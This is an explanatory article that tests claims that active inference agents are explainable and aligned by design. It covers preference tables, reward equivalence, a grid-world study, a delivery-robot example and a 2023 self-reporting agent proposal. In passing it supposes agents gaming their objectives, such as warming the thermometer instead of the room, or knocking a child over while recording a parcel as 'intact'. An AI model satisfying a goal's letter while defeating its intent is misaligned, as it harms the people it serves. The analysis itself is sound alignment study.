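# The claim that active inference agents are explainable and aligned by design

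## How an active inference agent works and what is claimed for it

Active inference is a theory of perception, learning and action that came out of neuroscience. In this theory, an agent has a probabilistic model of its surroundings and works to keep the model and its observations in agreement. It can revise the model, which is perception and learning, or change the world until the observations fit, which is action. Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London, led the theory's development. It applies his free energy principle, which started as an account of how the cerebral cortex responds to stimuli. The principle has since grown into the much broader claim that any system that persists can be described as if it were minimising surprise under a model of its world.

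Researchers have used active inference to model human and animal behaviour, and some have built software agents and robots on it. Many who build these agents argue that they are safer than most current AI, which uses deep neural networks. A network's knowledge and aims are spread over millions or billions of learned weights that few people can interpret, whereas a textbook active inference agent stores its model of the world in labelled tables and its goals in another table. In the white paper *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2022) call current systems largely "black boxes" and propose active inference as a basis for AI that people can audit. In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) go further and call the framework a recipe for safe decision-making.

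### Four tables

A hypothetical heater controller illustrates the parts of an active inference agent. The room is either cold or warm, but the controller can observe only the reading of a thermometer that is sometimes wrong. At each step it can heat or wait. The room's condition is a hidden state, meaning a feature of the world that the agent must infer. In the discrete form of active inference, time runs in steps, every variable takes one value from a fixed list, and the agent consists of four sets of numbers.

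| Part | What it holds | In the heater |
|---|---|---|
| A, the likelihood | The probability of each observation, given each hidden state | In a warm room the thermometer shows "warm" 90% of the time; in a cold room it shows "cold" 80% of the time |
| B, the transitions | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | Heating turns a cold room warm 90% of the time and keeps a warm room warm; waiting changes nothing |
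| C, the preferences | A probability distribution that favours the outcomes the designer wants | "Warm" reading 90%, "cold" reading 10% |
| D, the initial beliefs | The probability of each hidden state before any observation | Cold 50%, warm 50% |

A, B and D do the predicting. For a policy π, which in this literature means a sequence of actions and not a rule, they give the probability of any course of hidden states s and observations o:

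P(o₁…o_T, s₁…s_T | π) = P(s₁) × ∏ P(o_t | s_t) × ∏ P(s_t | s_{t−1}, π)

D supplies the first factor, A the second and B the third. Engineers in other fields call this structure a partially observed Markov decision process. C is also a probability distribution, but the agent uses it as the standard against which it compares its predictions. In active inference, the term "generative model" covers all four. Da Costa and colleagues likewise distinguish a prediction model from a preference model, and hold that the two describe an agent completely. The lettering is only a convention. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses C for beliefs about paths, the possible ways in which hidden states change.

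### Revising a belief

If the thermometer shows "cold", the controller uses Bayes' rule to raise its belief that the room is cold from 50% to 89%. "Belief" here means a probability distribution that the agent holds, not a psychological state.

With two hidden states this is schoolroom arithmetic. With many, the exact answer requires a sum over every combination of states, and the authors of the white paper concede that this makes for severe computational difficulty. The usual way round is to hold an approximate belief Q(s) and adjust it until a quantity that is easier to compute, the variational free energy, is as low as possible:

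F = D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s)] − E_Q(s)[ln P(o | s)]

D_KL is the KL divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The first term, complexity, measures how far the agent's new belief has moved from its prior belief. The second, accuracy, measures how well the new belief accounts for the observation. A belief with low free energy accounts for the observation without moving further from the prior than necessary.

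Free energy can also be written as F = −ln P(o) + D_KL[Q(s) ‖ P(s | o)]. Since a KL divergence is never negative, F can never fall below −ln P(o), the surprise of the observation under the model. If the heater had kept its even odds after the "cold" reading, its free energy would have been 1.26 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). With the revised belief, complexity is 0.34 and accuracy is −0.45, so free energy is 0.80. This equals the surprise of the reading, which the model had given a probability of 45%, so no other belief could lower it further.

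### Scoring a policy

Variational free energy concerns observations already in hand. To choose an action the agent needs a score for observations it has not yet made, and that score is the expected free energy:

G(π) = D_KL[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o | C)] + E_Q(s|π)[H[P(o | s)]]

The first term is risk, the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts under the policy and the outcomes preferred under C. The second is ambiguity, which measures how uncertain the observations would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state. H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Lower scores are better. When the heater looks one step ahead after the "cold" reading, its two options score as follows.

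| Policy | Predicted chance of a "warm" reading | Risk | Ambiguity | G | Probability of choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 84% | 0.02 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 77% |
| Wait | 28% | 1.10 | 0.48 | 1.58 | 23% |

Waiting scores badly on risk because it would probably leave the reading at "cold". It also scores somewhat worse on ambiguity, since this thermometer is less reliable in a cold room. The last column comes from a softmax, which turns scores into probabilities by taking exp(−G) for each policy and dividing by the total. In the 2025 paper, Friston and colleagues say their agents select policies this way. An agent can also just take the most probable action.

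Da Costa and colleagues set out a procedure for planning over longer horizons. The agent first infers its preferences over the future, given what has already happened. For every possible sequence of future actions, it then predicts the resulting states and observations and computes the expected free energy. It adds up the probabilities of all sequences that begin with the same next action, takes the action with the highest total, observes the result and starts again. With two possible actions at each of ten steps, there are already 1,024 sequences, so large models need shortcuts.

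They measure risk as the distance between predicted and preferred *states* of the world, whereas the formula above uses outcomes, meaning observations. The difference matters for safety. If the heater had a third action that warmed the thermometer but left the room cold, that action would score well under preferences over readings but not under preferences over the room itself, as long as the agent's model distinguished the room from the thermometer.

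The outcome form of G can also be written as the expected surprise of the outcomes under C, minus the information that the agent expects its observations to give about the hidden state. A good policy therefore brings about preferred outcomes and teaches the agent about the hidden state. The logarithm of a preference plays the role that reward plays in other methods, and the information term is why proponents describe the agents as curious. When the agent is still learning the numbers in its tables, policies that would help it estimate those numbers get a further bonus.

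### From a description to a recipe

The reason for writing a goal as a probability is self-evidencing, the central idea of the white paper by Friston and colleagues. The evidence for a model is the probability it assigns to the observations that actually arrive. Self-evidencing means perceiving, learning and acting to raise that probability. Perception adjusts beliefs, learning adjusts the model's parameters, and action changes the observations. The white paper applies the idea to everything that persists as a distinct thing. A rock's interior carries information about its surroundings, since it would not be solid if they were above its melting point. An animal has typical states and states in which it is almost never found, and it remains that kind of animal by staying in the typical ones.

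This description is nearly empty. Friston and colleagues, in 2025, call it "somewhat tautological" and explain that one can make it useful by specifying the preferred or characteristic states as priors in the generative model, then running the standard machinery. An animal's typical states have high probability because of the kind of thing the animal is. An engineer instead assigns high probability to the outcomes the customer wants. The heater's table C gives a "warm" reading 90%, although nothing about the heater makes warmth likely. A run of cold readings then fits the agent's model poorly, so the agent acts to end it. Critics and proponents dispute whether an agent built like this would also defend its own existence.

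According to the physics, persisting systems have characteristic states, but this doesn't determine which states to write into a machine. A person has to choose them. AI researchers call the task of getting this choice right value specification, and it is as unsolved for a table of preferences as for any other way of stating a goal.

### Readable beliefs, editable goals, caution and curiosity

Proponents make separate claims on behalf of this design, and the case for one does little to support another.

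Proponents of active inference claim that a person can read an agent's beliefs. Friston and colleagues say in the white paper that next-generation systems need "explicit beliefs" about the state of the world. They write that models with discrete hidden states are "explicitly queryable" and that an auditor can examine their inferences forensically. They add that users of non-probabilistic systems cannot tell how confident those systems are. The heater example supports the claim to a limited extent. Its belief that the room is cold can be read as 89%, but that number is meaningful to the reader only because a designer named one state "cold" and filled in row A to match. When an agent finds its own hidden states, the claim also requires that people can interpret those states. Friston and colleagues expect that they often will, because free energy penalises complexity and so learning should favour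 compact representations that separate the factors behind the data, which they say are easier for people to interpret. The formula for F does not refer to human categories, so this is a prediction about learning that experiments could support or refute.

On goals, Da Costa and colleagues say that the user can explicitly encode the agent's commitments and aims in its world model. These are easy to edit. Swapping the two numbers in the heater's table C, so that it favours "cold" readings, changes the scores to 1.84 for heating and 0.61 for waiting, and the agent waits without any retraining. But C does not contain everything that affects the agent's choices. The gap of 0.14 in ambiguity between the two policies comes from the thermometer's reliability and stays the same whatever C contains, so this controller has a slight bias towards warm rooms that no designer asked for. Da Costa and colleagues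 describe the same effect in people: someone who has lost their keys at night looks under the streetlight because a search there gives a clear answer. They present this as a point of contact with psychology, but it also complicates any attempt to learn an agent's aims by reading C alone.

The remaining claim is that the objective itself makes the agent both cautious and curious. Friston and colleagues call curiosity an existential imperative that works within bounds set by preferences. Da Costa and colleagues emphasise caution. They argue that minimising risk leads the agent to avoid disfavoured courses of events, which they consider crucial where an error could be catastrophic, as in robot-assisted surgery.

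The argument for caution is right about the direction of the effect. A KL divergence multiplies the predicted probability of each outcome by the logarithm of its ratio to the preferred probability, so an outcome that C makes very improbable raises risk when a policy gives it any real chance. But the effect can be small, because the logarithm grows slowly. If C gives an outcome a probability of one in a million, a policy that has a 1% chance of producing it and otherwise matches C has a risk of about 0.08 nats. That is less than the 0.14-nat difference in ambiguity between the heater's two policies, so an agent could accept the 1% chance in return for clearer observations. Lowering the probability in C to one in a trillion raises the risk only to 0.22 nats. A probability of exactly zero does forbid the outcome, because the risk becomes infinite. The agent's caution therefore depends on how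 small a probability the designer gives the outcome in C.

In the 2025 paper, Friston and colleagues instead treat punishment as a constraint. The agent deletes transitions into punished states before it plans a route to its goal. This is much stricter than a weighted score, but by their account it takes effect once the agent has observed the punishment, so it is a poor safeguard against an accident that must not happen even once.

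### What would count as explainable, aligned and by design

For these claims to be testable, the three words in the slogan need a meaning that an agent could fail to satisfy.

*Explainable* should mean that a person can get an explanation that is faithful, meaning it identifies the factors that produced the decision, and that the person can understand. A researcher can test faithfulness by changing one of those factors and checking whether the decision changes as the explanation implies, as in the swap in table C. To test understanding, the researcher can give people the explanation and ask them to predict what the agent will do next. An agent with fully accessible tables over states that nobody can name would pass the first test and probably fail the second.

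*Aligned* should mean that what the agent brings about is what the people it serves want, including in situations that its designer did not foresee. The test is to find cases where satisfying C literally differs from what the designer intended, such as the warmed thermometer, and see which one the agent does. Friston and colleagues instead take the alignment problem to be about matching human values with those of hypothetical conscious machines. They discuss it in terms of sympathy, the ability of agents to share parts of their models and take one another's perspective. Their white paper does not promise alignment, so it claims less than the phrase "aligned by design" does. They write that their approach "does not obviate the dangers associated with bias in AI technologies", and that some mixture of social policy, regulation and ethical norms will probably be needed as well.

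*By design* should mean that a property follows from the agent's form, so that every agent of that form has it before training or testing. One way to test this is to keep the form and change where the numbers come from. If a heater with hand-written tables is readable and one that learned its tables from data is not, then the readability came from writing the tables by hand, not from the form.

The generality of active inference makes it harder to claim that its agents are explainable by design. Reinforcement learning trains agents to collect a numerical reward, and Da Costa and colleagues prove that any such agent that meets their assumptions behaves exactly like an active inference agent under some *implicit* prediction and preference models. Friston and colleagues likewise cite a result that all canonical neural networks minimise free energy. If so, a network that no one can interpret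 can already be described as an active inference agent, and that description makes it no easier to interpret. Da Costa and colleagues also claim that whatever an active inference agent does can be explained by its world model and by how it combines exploring with exploiting what it knows, but the same would be true of that network. They leave the agent's internal representations aside and do not say which representations highly intelligent behaviour would need. Any safety advantage must come from building the model explicitly, with variables that people can name, which the mathematics of free energy does not require.

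### VERSES AI

Much of the case comes from people with a stake in it. The white paper lists the research lab of VERSES AI, a publicly traded company that marketed an agent platform called Genius, as an affiliation for all twenty authors. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* lists only universities and one other company, but it acknowledges Friston's input, and by 2025 Da Costa had a VERSES affiliation. *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* lists VERSES for nine of its ten authors.

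That company, VERSES AI, has left the field. It halved its staff in January 2026 (VERSES AI, *VERSES® Restructures to Focus on Core Target Market*, 2026), and in February it announced that both founders, Gabriel René and Dan Mapes, had resigned (VERSES AI, 2026). On 18 June it said that it would end its AI research and development and had accepted the resignation of Friston, its chief science officer (VERSES AI, 2026). It gave no reason for his departure. Its president and its chief technology officer left at the same time after disagreements with the board over unpaid wages and other matters. On 9 July it reported that the interim chief executive and the finance chief had also left (VERSES AI, 2026), and it now describes its AI work in the past tense.

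The June statement attributes the closure to limited capital, market conditions, the state of product development and the time still needed to reach revenue. Only the state of product development concerns the technology, and it doesn't show whether anyone could read or steer the agents. A company with a sound idea can still run out of money, so the closure is weak evidence against the argument. It does count against the timetable in the white paper, which allowed one year to reach the stage it matched with artificial general intelligence "in the popular narrative", and two years to reach agents that could take a user's perspective. The closure also removes the employer that paid for much of the work, so further tests of the claims by that group are less likely.

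Research on the underlying theory continues elsewhere. Maxwell Ramstead, the white paper's second author, has since co-founded another company, Noumenal Labs. He was to give an introductory talk on the free energy principle in the Netherlands on 17 September 2026. In his abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), he defends the principle's usefulness but concedes that parts of its promise have "yet to live up to the hype".

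## Goals written by hand: a grid-world experiment

Tables A, B and D describe the world, and an agent can learn them from experience. In most active inference agents, a person has to write table C by hand to describe what somebody wants. Few researchers have looked at how the numbers in C affect what an agent does and learns. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) studies this in a world so small that the designers knew everything in it, so goals should be as easy to state there as anywhere.

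### One goal, written four ways

The world is a three-by-three grid without obstacles. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the bottom right one. An episode lasts five time steps, which allows four moves. Each move goes up, down, left or right, so there are 256 policies. To reach the corner, the agent has to move down twice and right twice, in any order, so only six policies succeed.

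The agent always sees which square it is on, so table A holds no uncertainty and the ambiguity term in the expected free energy is zero. Every move has a fixed effect, but the agent doesn't know the effects at the start and must learn them in table B. The expected free energy of a policy is therefore its risk minus a bonus for what the agent would learn about B by following it. The preferences in C are over squares, not sensor readings, which rules out tricks like the warmed thermometer.

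Torresan and colleagues varied C in two ways. They made preferences either hard, with nearly all the probability on one square, or soft, with the probability spread out and higher on squares closer to the target. They also ran agents with and without *goal shaping*, in which the designer writes a separate preference distribution for each time step, so the agent has an intermediate square to aim for at every move. Without goal shaping, a single distribution centred on the final corner applies at every step. Ten agents of each of the four kinds played 200 episodes.

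| Preferences | Reaching the corner | Routes |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, with shaping | All ten agents in every episode from the 8th on | Kept to one |
| Soft, with shaping | Slower to learn; some agents still failed in several episodes after the 17th | Kept to one |
| Soft, without shaping | A sharp drop near episode 50, then at least 60% of agents in most episodes; on the goal square 15% of the time | Found all six |
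| Hard, without shaping | The same pattern with a smaller drop; on the goal square 14.2% of the time | Found all six |

The percentages in the last two rows are better than they look. They seem to count time steps, and an agent cannot reach the corner square before the fifth step, so the highest possible score would be 20%.

Torresan and colleagues compared each agent's learned table B with the true effects of the moves. The shaped agents' tables were less accurate because those agents kept repeating one route. The researchers suggest that unshaped agents might cope better if something blocked a path, though they did not test this. Shaping also requires the designer to know the right square for every step, which means already having solved the maze. The researchers expect this to be unfeasible in some more complex environments, where agents would have to find their own way.

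### The most probable plan and the action taken

Anyone can print such an agent's policies with their probabilities and see which one ranks highest. In this experiment, that list often predicted the agent's behavior poorly.

Each agent scored every policy by its expected free energy G and by a free energy F, which measures how well the policy fits the agent's observations and how firmly the agent can predict where it leads. The agent then computed the policies' probabilities with a softmax of −G − F. The two scores agreed only in agents with hard, shaped preferences, and those agents rated a successful route as the most probable. Agents with soft, shaped preferences used a route with a low F but a high G, so its probability barely stood out from the rest. Agents without shaping came to rate some failing policies above successful ones.

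Most of these agents reached the corner anyway, because they chose each move by the total probability of all the policies that called for it, not by the single most probable policy. Suppose one failing policy starts with a move left and has a probability of 5%, while three successful policies start with a move right and have 4% each. The failing policy is the most probable, but the agent moves right because the policies that start that way total 12%. The drops in success came from cases where the totals favored the wrong move.

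This affects how explainable such agents are. In the example above, it would be false to say that the agent moved right because its best plan was to go right. The true explanation is a sum over 256 policies. A program can print that sum, so the explanation is available, but it is longer than the readable plans might suggest.

Failing policies ranked highest because of how risk is calculated. Torresan and colleagues point out that a flat prediction is closer to a sharply peaked preference than a prediction with its peak in the wrong place. As an illustration, let C give the goal square 92% and each of the other eight squares 1%. If the agent knows that a policy will put it on a wrong square, the risk for that step is 4.6 nats. If it doesn't know where the policy leads and spreads its prediction evenly over all nine squares, the risk is only 1.9. Without shaping, a familiar, successful route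 that passes through three wrong squares totals 13.9 over its four moves, while an untried policy totals 7.6. With shaping, the familiar route matches the preferred square at every step and totals 0.3.

F counteracts this effect, since uncertain predictions raise it, but in the experiment it did not always outweigh the effect. Soft preferences reduced the problem. Torresan and colleagues describe the effect as a hidden drive to explore. In a maze it does little harm, because the agent tries an unfamiliar policy and learns where it leads. But it conflicts with Da Costa and colleagues' argument in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* that minimising risk makes an agent cautious. That argument works for outcomes the agent can predict, but in this grid, a policy could look safer than a route that worked because the agent did not know what the policy would do. A surgical robot with a similar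 table could rate an untried movement above a familiar one for the same reason.

The experiment used only forty agents, all with perfect sight, in one maze with no chance events. It shows that effects like these can occur, but not how common they are in larger systems.

### A delivery robot with two routes

In the grid, everybody agrees on what the agent should achieve. The designer's job is harder when outcomes must be weighed against each other. In an invented example, a delivery robot distinguishes three outcomes: the parcel arrives intact, it arrives broken, or it does not arrive. The robot always sees which has happened, so it can rank its routes by risk alone. The designer starts with preferences of 0.90 for intact, 0.02 for broken and 0.08 for undelivered. A colleague proposes 0.90, 0.001 and 0.099 instead.

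| Route | Intact | Broken | Undelivered | Risk with "broken" at 0.02 | Risk with "broken" at 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
| Careful | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.31 |

With the designer's table, the robot takes the fast route and breaks 15 of every 100 parcels. With the colleague's table, it takes the careful route, breaks 1 of every 100 and fails to deliver 39. Both tables specify that parcels should arrive intact and that breakage should be rare, and a reviewer who glanced at either would probably approve it.

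It is hard to say who could know which number is right. The 0.02 expresses how bad a broken parcel is relative to other outcomes. It isn't a measurement, or a wish in the ordinary sense, since nobody wants 2% of parcels to break. The designer's table makes a broken parcel 1.4 nats worse than an undelivered one, and the colleague's table makes it 4.6 nats worse. The company knows what it pays in damage claims, but its customers know what was in the parcels, and someone waiting for a vase would rate breakage differently from someone waiting for a pillow.

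Even a designer with a clear view of the costs could not check the number by looking at C. If the preference for "intact" stays at 0.90, the robot switches from the careful route to the fast one when the preference for "broken" passes about 0.0077, so rounding to 0.01 instead of 0.005 changes the route. The threshold also depends on the routes, so it would change if the company sent the robot to another city. The designer would have to run the robot, adjust the number and try again. The labelled table makes the number quick to adjust but doesn't show when to stop. Some proponents plan to infer the numbers from people's choices instead.

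### Preferences and rewards

Reinforcement learning engineers face the same task when they write a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The two kinds of number are closely related. Take any reward r(o) for each outcome o and turn it into a preference distribution:

P(o | C) = exp(r(o)) / Z, where Z is the sum of exp(r(o)) over all outcomes

Taking logarithms gives ln P(o | C) = r(o) − ln Z. Expected free energy is expected surprise under C minus the expected information gain, I(π), so:

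G(π) = −E_Q(o|π)[r(o)] + ln Z − I(π)

Z is the same for every policy, so it does not affect which policy is best. Apart from I(π), minimising expected free energy therefore means maximising expected reward. Conversely, the logarithm of any preference distribution without zeros is a reward function. Some researchers treat preferences and rewards as interchangeable. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia et al., 2022) describes this part of the objective as the log likelihood of preferred outcomes "or rewards". In applications to video games and similar tasks, researchers often use the task's own reward signal as the preferred observation.

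The information term makes active inference differ from simply maximising the expected logarithm of the preferences. The delivery robot always sees the outcome, so the information it expects to gain equals the entropy of its predicted outcomes. Less predictable routes therefore score better, other things being equal. If the designer sets the preferences to 0.90, 0.005 and 0.095, an agent that maximises their expected logarithm takes the fast route, which scores −1.00 against −1.03 for the careful one. The active inference agent takes the careful route, which has a risk of 0.31 against 0.38 for the fast one. It chooses that route because the results are more varied, not because it protects parcels.

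The entropy also makes the agent try to match the preference distribution, whereas a reward maximiser would aim for the best outcome in it. Under the designer's first table, a route that delivers every parcel intact has a risk of 0.11. A route that breaks two parcels in a hundred and loses eight reproduces the table exactly, so its risk is zero and the robot would choose it over the perfect route. The grid agents with soft, shaped preferences had a related problem. Each move in the grid has a fixed result, so no policy could produce the spread-out distributions in C. Every policy had a risk between 2 and 4, with no clear gap between success and failure.

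A designer can shrink this difference by making the preferences sharper. If C assigns "intact" a probability of 0.999, the perfect route has a risk of only 0.001. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves that in the limiting case, when C puts all its probability on the courses of events with the most reward, the action sequences that active inference selects also maximise reward. But an optimal agent must also adapt its later actions to whatever state it reaches, and the paper shows that the standard scheme guarantees this only when it plans a single step ahead. A recursive version called *sophisticated inference* achieves it for any finite number of steps. So a designer who copies a reward function into a standard active inference agent may not get the behaviour the reward function was written to produce.

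### Doubts about the objective

Advocates often present the lack of a reward function as an advantage. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), for instance, states that active inference needs no explicit reward function, shortly after introducing a distribution of preferred future observations to encode the goals. This accurately describes the notation, but Torresan and colleagues, who work with these agents, conclude that specifying the preference distribution "effectively corresponds to the design of a reward function". They compare hard and soft preferences to sparse and dense rewards, and goal shaping to reward shaping, a common practice in reinforcement learning.

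Critics had already made the comparison formally. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) examines active inference alongside *control as inference*, a method that restates reinforcement learning in terms of probability. Control as inference adds a yes-or-no variable to the model at each time step for whether the agent is acting optimally. The log probability of "yes" is the reward. The agent assumes the answer is always "yes" and infers which actions would make it so. Active inference has no such variable and puts the goals in the agent's prior over observations. When Millidge and colleagues moved the goals from that prior into the likelihood, the active inference objective became identical to that of control as inference in a fully observed world.

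On this analysis, active inference and control as inference differ mainly in where the goals go. As a result, active inference gains the information term, which directs exploration towards what the agent doesn't know, whereas control as inference explores at random. But active inference also loses the clean separation between the model of the world and the goals. An agent with a biased model predicts that it will get what it prefers, so a person who reads the model to find out what the agent expects would find its predictions mixed with its preferences. The four-table layout avoids this by keeping C apart from A, B and D, so an auditor needs to know which version a particular agent uses.

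The information term has an awkward history of its own. Proponents have argued that a system that minimises free energy must also minimise the free energy it expects in the future, and that curiosity follows from this. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, tried to carry out that derivation. They wrote down what they consider the natural extension of variational free energy to future observations and compared it with the expected free energy:

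Free energy of the future = E[ln Q(s | o) − ln P̃(o, s)]

Expected free energy = E[ln Q(s | π) − ln P̃(o, s)]

P̃ is the model with the goals built in, and both averages run over the states and observations that the policy is predicted to bring. The lines differ only in that the upper one uses the agent's belief about the state after seeing the observation, and the lower one uses its belief beforehand. Subtracting the lower line from the upper leaves E[ln Q(s | o) − ln Q(s | π)], which is the expected information gain. The expected free energy is therefore the free energy of the future minus the information gain. An agent that minimised the free energy of the future would seek its goals while learning as little as possible, because variational free energy always favours beliefs that stay close to the prior. The paper concludes that curiosity is in the expected free energy "by construction"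 and does not follow from minimising free energy.

They propose an alternative to it, the KL divergence between the future the agent predicts and the future it desires, which has the same information term and keeps the two models separate. They do not say that anyone should stop using the original. Their result weakens the claim that curiosity comes with the theory, because a designer has to choose the objective as well as the preferences, and the objective fixes how much weight information gets. One nat of information offsets one nat of log preference, so a designer who writes sharper preferences also makes the agent less curious, perhaps without meaning to.

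Champion, Bowman and colleagues found a further difficulty with preferences in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, first posted in 2024 and since revised. If preferences over hidden states and preferences over observations are to describe the same goal, the preferred observations have to be the ones that the preferred states would produce through table A. In the paper's example, a sensor reports the right one of two states 60% of the time, and the designer wants one reading to appear 80% of the time. Solving for the matching state preferences gives 2 and −1, which are not probabilities, because no mix of the two states would make the sensor give the same reading 80% of the time.

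The heater from the previous section is exactly at this limit. Its thermometer shows "warm" 90% of the time in a warm room and 20% of the time in a cold one, and its table C assigns a preferred probability of 90% to a "warm" reading. The matching preference over the room's state is that it is always warm. If the designer had set the preference for a "warm" reading to 95%, the room would have to be warm 107% of the time, which is impossible.

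Champion and colleagues stress that this is a problem for the mathematical derivations. Agents with hand-written tables can plan sensibly with either kind of preference, but the two kinds are not generally equivalent, and the arguments for them differ. In their 2022 book on active inference, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston derived the version with risk over states from the assumption that the agent will reach its preferred states, but Champion and colleagues could not recover the split into information gain and goal value from that version. The version with risk over observations gives that split and so supports the claims about curiosity, but Champion and colleagues found no rigorous justification for it. When observations reveal the state perfectly, as in the grid, the two versions coincide.

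An agent with preferences over states is less likely to warm the thermometer instead of the room, but someone must be able to name those states. Champion and colleagues note that states learned by deep neural networks may be tangled together and hard to interpret, which makes preferences over them difficult to write. In that case, preferences over observations may be the practical choice.

### The proponents' reply

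Friston, Da Costa and colleagues answer the doubts about foundations with an argument from physics. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) and *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), they start from the probabilities of the paths that a persisting system can take, and derive the expected free energy from the most likely ones. On this account, the overlap with other methods is not a problem. They call the expected free energy a "fairly universal objective function" and point out that its terms also appear in optimal experimental design and control as inference.

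Champion and colleagues accept that this derivation unifies the competing formulas when random fluctuations are vanishingly small. Sensors then have almost no noise, and the ambiguity term becomes redundant. Friston and colleagues keep the term in applications so that an agent seeks out situations where its observations are clear. It remains open whether the formulas can be unified for agents with noisy sensors, which most agents outside a simulation have.

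A more practical defence is that the preferences are explicit. Torresan and colleagues accept the parallel with reward, but say that how an agent uses the signal may matter more than what people call it, and that the preference distribution offers a transparent way to design behaviour. This is a fair point when the comparison is with systems whose goals nobody wrote down, such as a large neural network trained on human approval. It is a weaker one when the comparison is with a hand-written reward function, which is just as easy to read because reward is the logarithm of the preference distribution.

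The physics also leaves the numbers open, because it concerns the form of the objective. The delivery company would still have to choose between 0.02 and 0.001. So neither reply refutes the critics' argument that active inference moves the problem of specifying values without solving it. The critics have not shown that active inference makes the problem worse, except perhaps through the side effects of matching and of uncertain predictions, which a designer would have to know about.

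### Harms without a state

The discussion so far has assumed that the designer knows which outcomes to weigh. C is a probability distribution over the states or observations in the agent's model, so it cannot assign a number to anything the model leaves out. The delivery robot distinguishes three outcomes, all about the parcel. Suppose it has two fast routes, one along a main road and one through a school playground, and the three outcomes have probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 on both. The risk is 0.18 for each route, and the two risks stay equal whatever numbers the designer puts in C. If the robot knocks a child over and the parcel arrives undamaged, the robot records "intact", its most preferred outcome.

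To add the harm to the model, the designer has to create a state for it and fill in A so that the robot can recognise an injury from its sensors. B needs the probability that each route leads to an injury, which is hard to estimate for a rare event. C needs a preference value, which again raises the question of who knows the right one. A catch-all state for "something else went wrong" would still need an entry in A describing what the sensors would show. The designer could instead have software stop the robot whenever its observations fit the model badly, but that would help only if the sensors picked up the accident, and only once it was under way. An agent that learned new states by itself might add one for injured pedestrians, but nobody would have written a preference for it.

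Reward functions have the same blind spot, so this is no reason to prefer reinforcement learning. Explicit models do help an auditor, who can read the robot's three outcomes and notice that none of them mentions people. A neural network has no comparable list to read. But the auditor still has to think of what is missing, which gets harder as the robot's surroundings get more complicated. Torresan and colleagues could be sure that their agents' nine states left nothing out because they had built the world as well as the model.

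## An agent that reports its own reasons: the 2023 proposal

In the cases so far, anyone who wanted to know why an agent acted had to open its tables and do the arithmetic, which few people who might own a heater or a delivery robot could do. In *Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference*, Albarracin, Hipólito and colleagues (2023) propose an agent that would monitor its own reasoning and report its reasons in ordinary language. All seven authors listed the VERSES AI research lab as an affiliation.

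### The argument and the design

Albarracin and colleagues repeat the white paper's complaint that neural networks are opaque. They argue that active inference agents avoid this problem because each one commits to a generative model. At one level, they write, that commitment "dissolves the explainability problem", because it gives direct access to the agent's beliefs and to how it updates them. The factors in the model carry explicit labels, so a reader can see what each one contributes from the model's structure. They add the condition that the reader must be fluent in how such models work.

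The rest of the design, which is meant for everyone else, stacks three models so that the beliefs formed at one level become the data for the level above.

| Level | What it infers | What it uses as data |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom | The state of the world and the policy to follow | Observations |
| Middle | What the agent is attending to | The bottom level's beliefs |
| Top | The agent's awareness of where its attention is | The middle level's beliefs |

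Higher levels also influence lower ones. Attention in this literature means precision, the weight an agent gives to an observation. In the heater, this can be modelled by raising every entry of table A to a power γ and rescaling so that the probabilities for each room still sum to one. With γ at 1, the table is unchanged, and a "cold" reading still gives an 89% belief that the room is cold. With γ at 0.5, the controller discounts the thermometer, and the same reading raises the belief only to 73%. A controller with a middle level could represent γ and report it, which would be useful because a reader can't tell from the 73% alone whether the thermometer was poor or the controller had discounted it.

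The paper calls a mental process "transparent" when the system works through it without representing it, as a person looks through a clean window at a tree. The process becomes "opaque" when the system represents it, as when the person notices that they are looking at a tree. This roughly reverses the meaning in AI policy, where people can inspect a transparent system. *‘Seeing the Dark’* (Limanowski and Friston, 2018) had tied this kind of opacity to precision.

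The last part is an interface that turns the agent's internal model into sentences. Albarracin and colleagues suggest using a large language model for this. They accept that a language model is itself a black box, but think it is a useful addition to a core that people can audit.

The paper proposes this system but reports no implementation, simulation or test with users. Its three figures are diagrams from an earlier paper on attention. The 2023 paper leaves methods for auditing the system to future research.

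### What the earlier simulations did

The diagrams come from Sandved-Smith, Hesp and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a computational phenomenology of mental action*. They simulated an agent that had to keep its attention on an object while its mind wandered. The model treats a shift of attention as an action, so the agent chooses among policies over its own cognitive states much as the heater chooses between heating and waiting. A further level represents meta-awareness, the noticing of one's own state of mind, and sets how precisely the agent's observations indicate its cognitive state. *Metacognitive Feelings*, a paper on people's feelings about their own thinking, likens the agent's cycles of wandering and refocusing to those of meditation. Sandved-Smith and colleagues did not fit the model to data, which they left for later work. Their simulation concerned the experience of losing and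 regaining focus, and it did not include a user who wanted to know why the agent made a decision.

The 2023 paper cites Smith, Lane and Parr (2019), *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying emotional awareness*, as evidence that active inference systems can report on themselves in terms users readily understand. Their model reproduces how people recognise and report their own emotions. They also simulated seven mechanisms that, alone or together, produce poor emotional awareness, such as mistaking an emotion for a bodily complaint or sorting emotions into very coarse categories. But this means that a self-reporting agent can go wrong in at least seven ways, and different faults can lead to similar bad reports. Smith and colleagues suggest using brain imaging to find out which mechanism is at work in a person, since the reports may not settle it.

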